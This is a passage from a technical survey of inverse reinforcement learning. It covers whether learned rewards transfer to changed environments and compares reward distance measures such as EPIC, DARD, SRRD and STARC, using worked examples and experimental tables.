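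They compared AIRL with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward, so they ran its old policy in the new environment. Scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Unchanged ant | Disabled ant | Maze with moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, old policy | 1,358.7 | −58.8 | −29.9 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | 1,238.6 | −41.4 | −31.2 |
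| AIRL, reward on states only | 1,089.3 | 130.3 | −8.82 |
| Training on the true reward | 1,537.9 | 315.5 | −8.45 |

The scores for the unchanged ant come from a separate imitation benchmark, so their sizes can't be compared directly with the disabled ant's scores. But the three learners rank in the opposite order on the disabled ant. A researcher who tested only the unchanged ant would have chosen GAIL, whose policy does not move the disabled ant forward. The disabled ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs.

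A state-only reward does not guarantee transfer. An older adversarial method, which classifies whole trajectories instead of single moves, scored −43.4 on the disabled ant and −41.8 in the maze even with a state-only reward. Fu and colleagues report that it also had trouble learning the original tasks. AIRL's own state-only reward fell well short of the true reward on the disabled ant. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance in the original environment. On a simulated running cheetah, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 with a reward on states and actions.

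*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused these transfer environments and reported that a learned reward helped to train new policies without new demonstrations. This supports the original finding but doesn't show how far it extends beyond those tasks. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-examines the conditions for such transfer, studies how the rewards work with different policy-training algorithms, and proposes a hybrid framework.

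*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) deliberately puts transition information into the reward. It estimates the transition probabilities and uses them to calculate the average shaping term. The paper reports that this improves performance in environments with random transitions and reduces the amount of data needed. An engineer who moved such a reward to another environment would have to recalculate the shaping term with the new transition probabilities, because the old term would introduce the error derived above.

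### Demonstrations from more than one environment

Learning a reward that depends only on the state works only if the true reward does too. A learner can avoid this assumption by observing the expert in more than one environment.

At the junction, suppose the expert is a softmax agent with β = 1, so that the probabilities of going left and right reveal the difference in long-run value between them. Write x_L and x_R for the rewards for taking the left and right corridors, and c and e for the rewards in the charging room and the empty room. The original building gives the first equation below, and the building with crossed corridors gives the second:

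$$(x_L + 0.9c) - (x_R + 0.9e) = 9$$

$$(x_L + 0.9e) - (x_R + 0.9c) = -9$$

The learner can't tell from the original building alone whether the expert likes the left corridor or the charging room. Adding the equations gives x_L = x_R, and subtracting them gives c − e = 10. This means the expert cares about the room and is indifferent between the corridors, so the learner can predict what the expert would do in either building.

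Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result for experts whose choices are partly random. Two experts' policies determine their shared reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ such that, roughly, adding a constant is the only change to the reward that counts as shaping for both experts.

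Two discount factors can replace the two buildings. In the original building, an expert with γ = 0.9 shows a gap of 9 between left and right, and one with γ = 0.5 shows a gap of 5. The difference of 4 must equal 0.4(c − e), so c − e is again 10.

This works only if the learner knows the discount factors. A learner that mixes up the two experts would conclude that x_L − x_R = 14 and c − e = −10. This reward fits both experts' behaviour perfectly, but a robot using it goes to the empty room once the corridors cross. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a similar problem in a toy domain with two experts. For every pair of discount factors on a fine grid, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40 percent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

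Researchers can check in advance whether a set of environments is varied enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues (2022) give a necessary and sufficient condition for this, based on the rank of a matrix, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also give conditions under which the data is enough to train an optimal agent in a new environment even though the reward remains ambiguous. This is possible because acting optimally in the new environment might not require the comparisons that remain unsettled.

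These results assume that the expert's exact policy is known, but estimating it can require a lot of data. With a gap of 9 and β = 1, the expert at the junction takes the wrong corridor about once in 8,100 visits. A learner with a few hundred demonstrations would probably never see a mistake, so it would know which corridor the expert prefers but not by how much.

The environments also have to differ enough. Suppose that in the second building the corridors lead to the wrong rooms only 1 percent of the time, instead of always. The gap between left and right falls only from 9 to 8.82, and the learner has to infer c − e from this difference of 0.18. An error of 0.1 in measuring the second gap changes the estimate of c − e by about 5.6. When the corridors always lead to the wrong rooms, the same error changes it by less than 0.06.

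Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this kind of difference between environments with principal angles, which extend the angle between two planes to higher dimensions. In each environment, an expert's behaviour cannot reveal whether shaping terms calculated with that environment's transition probabilities have been added to the reward. The first angle between two environments' sets of shaping terms is always zero because both sets contain the constants. A larger second angle gives a better guarantee on how well a reward learned from two experts transfers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also note that a reward learned from a single expert, with no restriction on the reward, cannot transfer exactly even to all environments very close to the original.

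### Checking the values of all policies

Zhao and colleagues approach transfer through the values that two rewards give to the same policies. Their distance d^π, which appeared earlier, considers a single policy π, so it was zero for F under the expert's policy. A stricter version takes the largest such distance over all policies:

$$d^{\text{all}}(R,\hat R) = \max_{\pi}\, d^{\pi}(R,\hat R)$$

In the three-exit example, this distance is the largest error in the reward for any exit, which is 8 for F and 1.5 for N. N is therefore better by this measure, although F has the lower ordinary value difference.

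If the distance is ε, no policy's value is wrong by more than ε, so a robot that plans exactly with the learned reward gets within 2ε of the best possible true value. Locking a door only removes policies, so the same bound covers every room in the earlier table. But a reward at a large distance from the true one can still produce optimal plans. For example, the doubled weights (20, 16, 0) are at a distance of 10 from the true ones and lead to the best exit whichever doors are open.

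A new environment can also take the agent to places that rarely appeared in the training data. Zhao and colleagues measure this by how many times more often a policy in the new environment takes an action in a state than the data-collecting policy did in the old one, and call the largest such ratio C. If the data-collecting policy uses a staircase in 1 percent of runs, and a good policy in the new environment uses it in every run, C is at least 100. The amount of data their offline guarantee requires grows in proportion to C. If the data-collecting policy never used the staircase, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

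With enough data, their earlier guarantee carries over to planning in the new environment. The loss is at most the reward's error plus the planner's error, plus 2ε̄ if the policy used for comparison falls short of the optimum by ε̄. The guarantee has a limitation, however, because it measures the loss with a reward that fits the expert, which may not be the true one. Zhao and colleagues describe the fitting rewards with a formula based on Ng and Russell's result:

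$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[V(s')\big] - \text{penalty}(s,a)$$

V can be chosen freely, as can the penalties for actions the expert doesn't take, provided they are zero or more. The version here omits the step number and applies to tasks of fixed length without discounting. In the three-exit example, choosing V = 10 with penalties of 2 for exit B and 10 for exit C gives the true reward. Changing the penalties to 10 for B and 5 for C gives F. An algorithm could therefore estimate F perfectly, satisfy the guarantee, and still send the robot to exit C when A is locked.

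When Zhao and colleagues consider how to learn rewards that fit an expert in the new environment, they assume that any reward that fits the expert in the old environment also fits in the new one. They acknowledge that this may hold only approximately in practice, when the two environments are very similar. The assumption fails in the locked-door example, because F fits an expert who leaves by A but not one who has to leave by B.

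### Choosing where to watch the expert

An experimenter who can change the environment can choose which comparisons the expert makes. Suppose the experimenter leaves exit B open but replaces exit A with a lottery that lets the expert out by A with probability p and by C otherwise. An expert with the true weights prefers the lottery if 10p is more than 8. The expert therefore chooses B at p = 0.5 and p = 0.75, and the lottery at p = 0.875 and p = 0.8125. These four experiments place the value of exit B between 7.5 and 8.125 on a scale where A is 10 and C is 0. Each further experiment can halve that range.

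In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that a learner that can choose any transitions can reconstruct the reward as fully as is theoretically possible with a logarithmic number of experiments. If the learner must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

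Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar problem with a fixed set of environments and a limited number of demonstrations. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can cheaply change an object's weight or friction, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. They judge a learned reward r by its largest loss over the available set 𝒫:

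$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \Big( V_P^{*}(r^{E}) - V_P^{\pi_P(r)}(r^{E}) \Big)$$

Here r^E is the expert's reward, and π_P(r) is the optimal policy for r in environment P. This is the value difference in the worst environment, except that the values include a bonus for randomness. Without the bonus, it would be 8 for F and 2 for N across the four rooms in the earlier table.

The method first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the best policy depends most on parts of the reward that the data has not yet determined. The worst-case loss is guaranteed to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, regardless of how many environments are available. The rate is this fast because, for agents with a randomness bonus, the loss grows with the square of a small error in the reward.

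In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal with a known level of randomness. If the expert falls short of this, the bound gains a term proportional to the shortfall. The guarantee also extends to environments outside the available set, but with an error that more data cannot remove. For example, if none of the available rooms has a fourth exit, demonstrations in them may never show how much the expert would value one.

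## Can rewards be compared without training a policy?

Computing a value difference requires solving for a policy, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment, and the result holds only for that environment. Several researchers have therefore looked for a way to calculate a distance from the two reward functions alone. The difficulty is that every reward function has infinitely many variants that produce the same behaviour, which is the problem that stopped Choi and Kim.

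The distances in this literature are computed in three steps. The first, canonicalisation, replaces each reward with its standard equivalent, which removes potential shaping and sometimes other harmless changes. The second divides each result by its size, so that a reward and its double become identical. The third measures how far apart the two results are. This gives a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two different objects, here two rewards that count as equivalent. Like an ordinary distance, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third reward is never shorter than going directly.

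### Standardising the three exits

In the three-exit example, the agent makes one decision, so the only changes to the reward that preserve the ranking of all policies are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Subtracting each weight vector's mean removes the constant, and dividing the result by its Euclidean length removes the scale.

| Reward | Centred weights | Length | Standardised weights | Distance from true reward |
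|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (4, 2, −6) | 7.48 | (0.53, 0.27, −0.80) | 0 |
| F | (5, −5, 0) | 7.07 | (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 1.27 |
| N | (2.83, 3.33, −6.17) | 7.56 | (0.37, 0.44, −0.82) | 0.24 |

The standardised distance is 0 for rewards that rank all policies in the same order and 2, the maximum, for rewards that rank them in reverse. Multiplying the true weights by 100 gave a raw distance of 1,268 from the originals, but the standardised distance is 0. The two tiny, opposite rewards had a raw distance of 0.026, but their standardised distance is 2.

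N is closer than F by the standardised distance, although F has the lower value difference. The value difference depends only on the policy that is best for the learned reward, while the standardised distance reflects how the learned reward ranks all policies. The corresponding loss, worst-case regret, is therefore broader. Suppose a robot switches from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as high. The worst-case regret is the largest loss of true reward that such a switch can cause, as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns.

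The worst switch allowed under F is from a coin toss between exits A and B to exit C. Both options have an expected return of 5 under F, but the switch lowers the expected true return from 9 to 0. True returns range from 0 to 10, so the worst-case regret is 0.90.

For N, the worst switch starts from exit A, which is worth 9 under N. A policy that leaves by B with probability 18/19 and by C otherwise is also worth 9 under N, but its true value is 7.58. The switch loses 2.42 in true value, so the worst-case regret is 0.24. An agent that is still learning can make switches like this, as F's half-trained robot did when it went from B to C.

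### EPIC

The first distance of this kind for problems with many states came from Gleave and colleagues, who called it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its canonical form is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S and S′ are two states drawn independently from some chosen distribution, and A is an action drawn from another. Suppose somebody has shaped the reward with a potential Φ, whose average over states is Φ̄. Each of the four terms then changes as follows.

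| Term | Meaning | Added by shaping |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | Reward for the move itself | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γ𝔼[R(s′, A, S′)] | Average reward for leaving the next state, discounted | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| −𝔼[R(s, A, S′)] | Minus the average reward for leaving the present state | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γ𝔼[R(S, A, S′)] | Minus the average reward over all moves, discounted | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The last column adds up to zero, so the canonical form is the same with or without shaping. It works on the earlier example in which an agent picks one of two rooms and then exits, with γ = 0.9 and the four states equally likely:

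| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to left room | 0 | −22 | 1.24 |
| Left room to end | 10 | 30 | 6.49 |
| Start to right room | 0 | 23 | 0.79 |
| Right room to end | 8 | −22 | 4.99 |

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, a number from −1 to 1 that ignores added constants and positive scaling, and converts it to a distance:

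$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for identical rewards, 1 for opposite rewards and about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards. If the three exits count equally, ρ is 0.19 for F and 0.97 for N, which gives EPIC distances of 0.64 and 0.12. These are exactly half the standardised distances above.

The correlation depends on how much each move counts. EPIC sets these weights with a "coverage distribution", which gives every move a probability and in practice often comes from recording a policy in action. The choice of distribution can decide the result. If it leaves out exit C, only A and B remain. F ranks those two correctly, so its distance drops to 0, and N ranks them wrongly, so its distance rises to 1.

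Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss in true return J when the robot follows π̂, the best policy for the learned reward R̂, instead of π\*, the best policy for the true reward R:

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

The norm ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the moves the robot would make. Neither policy may make a move more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution at any time step. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, so it also applies to untried environments where K is finite.

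The constants in the bound are large. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/(8K). With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, K could be 40,000, and the distance would have to be below about 0.000003. The theorem shows that the loss vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but EPIC's usefulness at ordinary distances has to be tested experimentally.

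Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two simpler methods. The first uses the distance Choi and Kim considered, which is the smallest distance over all harmless variants, approximated by gradient descent. The second correlates the total returns of whole episodes. In a task where a point moves along a line, both methods gave a distance of more than 0.5 between a reward and its shaped version, on a scale from 0 to 1, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. The gradient search took 31 hours, and a rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

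EPIC can also separate rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. On a small grid, one reward favours a path along the edge of a cliff, and another has a penalty for falling off. They have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends to, but not if the ground is slippery. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

### Predicting returns in a changed maze

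Gleave and colleagues then tested whether EPIC distance predicts a trained policy's return. They learned rewards by four methods in Fu and colleagues' maze task. One method fitted a network to the true reward's values by regression, another trained a network on comparisons between trajectories, and the other two were versions of AIRL, which learned from demonstrations. They measured each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward in the training maze, then trained new policies in that maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns are averages over nine training runs, and higher is better.

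| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
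| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, those at a distance of 0.1 or less from the true reward produced good policies in both mazes, and those at 0.4 or more produced bad ones. The experiment gives little evidence about the effect of smaller differences in distance. The reward learned from comparisons is about twice as far from the true reward as the one learned by regression, yet it produced the best policies in the altered maze, better even than those trained on the true reward.

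The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the training maze, close to the true reward's −5.19. The rewards failed only when used to train a new policy, a weakness that McKinney and colleagues later studied. The state-only result conflicts with that of Fu and colleagues, whose state-only AIRL reward did almost as well as the true reward after the wall moved. Gleave and colleagues found AIRL's training slow and unstable, which may explain some of the difference.

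Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward in the table, Mirage, to make the method fail. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random moves rarely reach that spot and the expert never goes near it, so the distance is tiny under either coverage distribution, even though a policy trained on Mirage fails completely. A mixture of expert and random moves gets past the wall and then wanders to the spot, which raises the distance to 0.397. Any test that treats a reward as a black box, including training a policy and watching it, cannot detect differences on moves it never samples. Gleave and colleagues recommend coverage that is broad but plausible.

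### Moves that cannot happen

EPIC's canonical form averages over pairs of states drawn independently, so it includes rewards for moves that no agent could make. The example with two rooms has 16 pairs of states, but only four are possible moves. The two rewards had the same canonical form because I applied the shaping formula to all 16.

A learned reward has no training data for the other twelve. Suppose it matches the shaped reward on the four possible moves and returns zero for the rest. It still produces perfect behaviour in the building, but its EPIC distance from the original reward, measured over the four possible moves, is 0.64.

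Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward's value for that move is likely to be arbitrary. Their distance, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps EPIC's Pearson step but uses a model of the environment to choose the moves in the averages:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

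S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ a state that can follow s′. In the building with two rooms, this gives 0.9 for going left, −0.9 for going right and 0 for leaving either room, whether we start from the original reward or the shaped one. The calculation uses only possible moves, so arbitrary values for impossible moves don't affect it, and the distance is zero.

In larger problems the last term can still include impossible moves, because S″ is a state that follows s′ and may not be reachable from S′. Wulfe and colleagues accept this as a small error, since S′ and S″ are both near the move being evaluated.

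They tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher a robot arm has to touch a target. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured with coverage from random actions, and the return of a policy trained on that reward, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Reward | DARD | EPIC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
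| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible moves | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible moves | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The first reward for each task was made by hand as a check. It equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and random noise on all others. EPIC places it far from the true reward, although it trains excellent policies. In Reacher, EPIC also ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order. When Wulfe and colleagues trained the regression reward on impossible moves as well, its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls fell from 0.690 to 0.014, which supports their explanation of EPIC's errors.

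DARD orders the learned rewards correctly, but the size of its distances is hard to interpret. In Reacher, return falls from 82.3 to 32.8 as the DARD distance rises from 0.050 to 0.064, while a much larger rise in Bouncing Balls goes with a loss of about a tenth of the return. DARD also works poorly where neighbouring moves earn nearly the same reward, as when a robot takes very short steps and the reward is its distance to a goal. The comparison then depends mostly on noise in the learned reward.

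### When the data has gaps

Sometimes an evaluator has only a record of moves and their rewards, and cannot find out the reward for any other move. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that steps only to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400 different moves. EPIC's averages are then missing many entries, so the shaping no longer cancels.

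They show the effect on eight states by shaping the same reward with 1,000 random potentials and computing the canonical reward for one move each time. The 1,000 results are identical when no moves are missing from the data. Their standard deviation is 2.84 when about a third of the moves are missing and 7.36 when about 77 percent are missing. For comparison, the original reward for every move is 1.

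Their remedy, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over moves in the record and then adds terms to cancel the shaping that remains:

$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &- \bar R(s,S_2) + \gamma\big[\bar R(s',S_1) - \bar R(S_3,S_4)\big] \\ &+ \gamma\big[\bar R(S_3,S_6) - \bar R(S_2,S_6)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\bar R(S_1,S_5) - \bar R(S_4,S_5)\big] \end{aligned}$$

Here R̄(X, Y) is the average reward, over actions, for moves from X to Y. S₁ contains states that follow s′, and S₂ contains states that follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all recorded moves, and S₄ the states that follow them. The first line resembles EPIC, but some shaping remains because these groups of states have different average potentials. The second line removes it, using states S₅ and S₆ that follow S₁ and S₂ respectively. Two of the new terms can still require moves missing from the record,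 though the record usually contains some of the moves they need.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the remaining error of M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward. The proof assumes that moves that follow the environment's normal course are rarely missing. The comparison also favours SRRD because it divides the leftover shaping by a quantity that grows with the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has eight terms and the others have four, so a smaller ratio need not mean less leftover shaping.

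The experiments are more persuasive. On 20 × 20 grids, SRRD needed less data than DARD or EPIC to identify two rewards as shaped versions of the same one. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did almost no better than a plain correlation without canonicalisation.

In a second test, Nyanhongo and colleagues identified which of several agents a reward came from by using the distances to compare it with rewards from known agents. Across 28 combinations of task and type of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. With game scores from StarCraft II as the rewards, SRRD was right 76.5 percent of the time, against 69.5 for DARD and 67.4 for EPIC. This shows that SRRD can tell agents apart, which is a different task from predicting how much value a policy would lose.

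### STARC

Skalse and colleagues asked what a distance would need in order to be large exactly when the loss can be large. Their answer is a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). A STARC metric uses a canonicalisation function c, a norm n and a distance m:

$$d(R,\hat R) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R)}{n(c(R))},\; \frac{c(\hat R)}{n(c(\hat R))}\right)$$

If c(R) is zero everywhere, it is not divided and stays zero. The function c must be linear and must give two rewards the same canonical form if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, whereas EPIC and DARD remove only the shaping. By the equivalence theorem described earlier, a STARC distance is therefore zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in the given environment.

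One such function, which Skalse and colleagues call Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), uses the value function of any fixed policy π:

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

Averaging over the next state removes the effect of redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V^π by Φ, so the two value terms cancel the shaping term. In the three-exit example, the value of a policy that picks exits at random is the mean of the weights, so VAL subtracts the mean. The distances of 1.27 and 0.24 are therefore STARC distances.

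The main theorem bounds the worst-case regret from both sides:

$$L\,d(R,\hat R) \;\leq\; \text{worst-case regret} \;\leq\; U\,d(R,\hat R)$$

The positive constants L and U depend on the environment and on the choice of c, n and m, but not on the rewards. The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small regret. The lower bound means that when the distance is large, there is always some switch of policy that is acceptable under the learned reward but loses a lot of true reward.

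The theorem can be pictured geometrically by using the long-run totals μ(π) as coordinates, with one feature for every possible move. Each policy is then a point, and in the three-exit example the policies form a triangle with an exit at each corner. A reward function gives a direction across the triangle in which return increases. The true reward's direction differs from N's by about 14 degrees and from F's by about 79 degrees. The wider the angle, the more a change of policy can increase return under the learned reward while reducing it under the true one.

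Any two distances with both bounds must agree up to constant factors, because each stays within fixed multiples of the same regret. Mathematicians call such distances bilipschitz equivalent: one is always at least ℓ times and at most u times the other, for some positive ℓ and u. Skalse and colleagues conclude that one should not expect to improve on STARC in any substantial way. Constant factors still leave room for disagreement about individual rewards, however:

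| Learned reward | Distance, VAL with random exits | Distance, VAL with exit A | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 16, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| F | 1.27 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (−10, −8, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Both columns show distances under valid STARC metrics that differ only in the policy VAL uses. In the first column, F is further from the true reward than a reward of zero everywhere is. In the second it is nearer, which is consistent with the regret.

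To see which canonicalisations and norms work well, Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. They calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the regret from following an optimal policy. With Euclidean norms, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. With sums of absolute values instead, VAL reached 0.873. A poor choice of norms lowered the correlation far more than a poor choice of canonicalisation, and one combination of norms reduced EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

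These are exact calculations on small problems with known transitions and no learned rewards, so they test neither the noise that troubled Wulfe and colleagues nor performance in a changed environment. In the continuous Reacher task, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances from samples. They got 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward and 1.71 for its negative, when the exact distances are 0 and 2. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but nobody could have told from 0.90 that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward.

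Nyanhongo and colleagues object that VAL needs a value function for each reward, which takes repeated calculation and partly defeats the purpose of avoiding policy training. But VAL can use a random policy, because the policy never has to improve, so it avoids the risk that a search for the best policy fails. The objection is stronger when the evaluator has only a fixed record of moves and no simulator.

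### Which environments should count?

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret measured relative to the range of returns. This doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues' bound, which uses the overall size of the reward, ‖R‖₂, because that size can be very large even when the choice of policy makes little difference to the return.

Suppose it rains half the time outside the room with three exits. Both rewards add 1,000 if the robot comes out dry and subtract 1,000 if it comes out wet, whichever exit it takes. Averaged over the weather, the true reward is still (10, 8, 0), but the learned one is (−10, −8, 0), which ranks every policy in reverse. A robot that follows the learned reward therefore leaves by exit C and gets an average true reward of 0 instead of 10. Yet the EPIC distance is only 0.004, because the shared weather term makes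 the two rewards almost perfectly correlated. STARC averages over the weather before comparing the rewards, and its distance is 2.

The small EPIC distance is defensible if the building might change. If somebody added a covered exit, both rewards would lead the robot through it, so they would agree on a choice worth 1,000 points. EPIC, which needs no transition model, counts this agreement, while STARC leaves it out because it affects nothing in the present room.

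The advantage reward from the junction with two corridors is the opposite case. In the original building it ranks all policies correctly, so its STARC distance from the true reward is zero, yet it sent the robot to the empty room once the corridors crossed. EPIC can detect the problem beforehand if its coverage distribution includes moves from the left corridor to the empty room. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can recalculate STARC with the new environment's transitions. That works when the evaluator knows the new environment or can sample from it, but not when the aim is to cover environments nobody has seen. They also describe variants that don't depend on the transitions, but these have weaker guarantees.

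Gleave and colleagues point out that a distance between rewards can't give a lower bound on regret in every environment if it is independent of the environment. In their earlier example of an agent that moves to a random state whatever it does, the regret is always zero. A distance that ignores the transitions has the same positive value there as anywhere else, so no positive multiple of it can stay below the regret. STARC avoids this because its distance changes with the environment. Where actions make no difference, every canonical reward is zero, so the distance is zero too.

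Measuring regret against the range is open to objection. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that comparisons with the best case don't separate beneficial from detrimental performance. In the earlier example, where the exits gave rewards of 1,000, 999.99 and 999.98, a robot that takes the 999.98 exit has a regret of 100 percent but still does a lot of good.

### Recent uses

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances for offline evaluation when a dataset contains true rewards. In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) also use EPIC to choose among many skills that a robot arm has already learned, each with its own internal reward. For a new task, they pick the skill whose reward has the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward, without trying any skill out.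 On a pushing task, the chosen skill scored 80.2, compared with 75.4 for a similar search that used trials and 51.5 for a random skill. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) builds on a version of EPIC for rewards that depend only on camera images.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) learns how much weight a person gives to different priorities. It reports the absolute error in the learned weights, and it also reports average and worst-case regret as shares of the available range of utility. The decisions it studies are simple enough that linear programming can find the worst-case regret exactly.

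*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides the least favourable evidence for EPIC. It studies methods that repeatedly revise a reward function and keep the version that trains the best policy. On ten robot-arm tasks and a set of simulated bodies, later rewards trained better policies but came no closer to the reference reward. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the simulated bodies, though it reached −0.4 and +0.4 on individual tasks.

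One possible reason is coverage. The study sampled moves from a competent policy, and in the maze experiment expert moves alone gave Mirage a distance of almost zero. The theory also allows for such a result, because EPIC distance gives no lower bound on regret. A reward can be far from the reference and still train a good policy, especially when the search selects rewards that train good policies.

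## What can be measured when the true reward is unknown?

EPIC and STARC avoid training a policy, but they can only be used when the true reward is known, because they compare the learned reward with it. The value difference also requires the true reward, so Arora and Doshi restrict it to "formative evaluations", meaning tests that researchers run while developing a method, on problems where they already know the true reward. An engineer who has learned a reward from a real driver may still be able to show that the loss is below some limit, either for every reward of a certain form or for most of the rewards that fit the driver's behaviour.

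### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng found a limit of the first kind in 2004, using the fact that a policy's value is w · μ(π), the reward weights times the policy's feature totals. The difference in value between the expert and a learned policy π̂ is then

$$V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat\pi} = w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\hat\pi)\big) \;\leq\; \lVert w\rVert_2\,\big\lVert \mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\hat\pi)\big\rVert_2$$

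The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths. So if the weight vector has length at most 1 and the feature totals are within ε of each other, the loss is at most ε. This holds for every such weight vector, so nobody has to know which one is true.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives a tighter limit on the loss for weights whose absolute values add up to 1. The worst reward for the learner then puts all its weight on the feature where the two totals differ most, so the loss is at most that difference.

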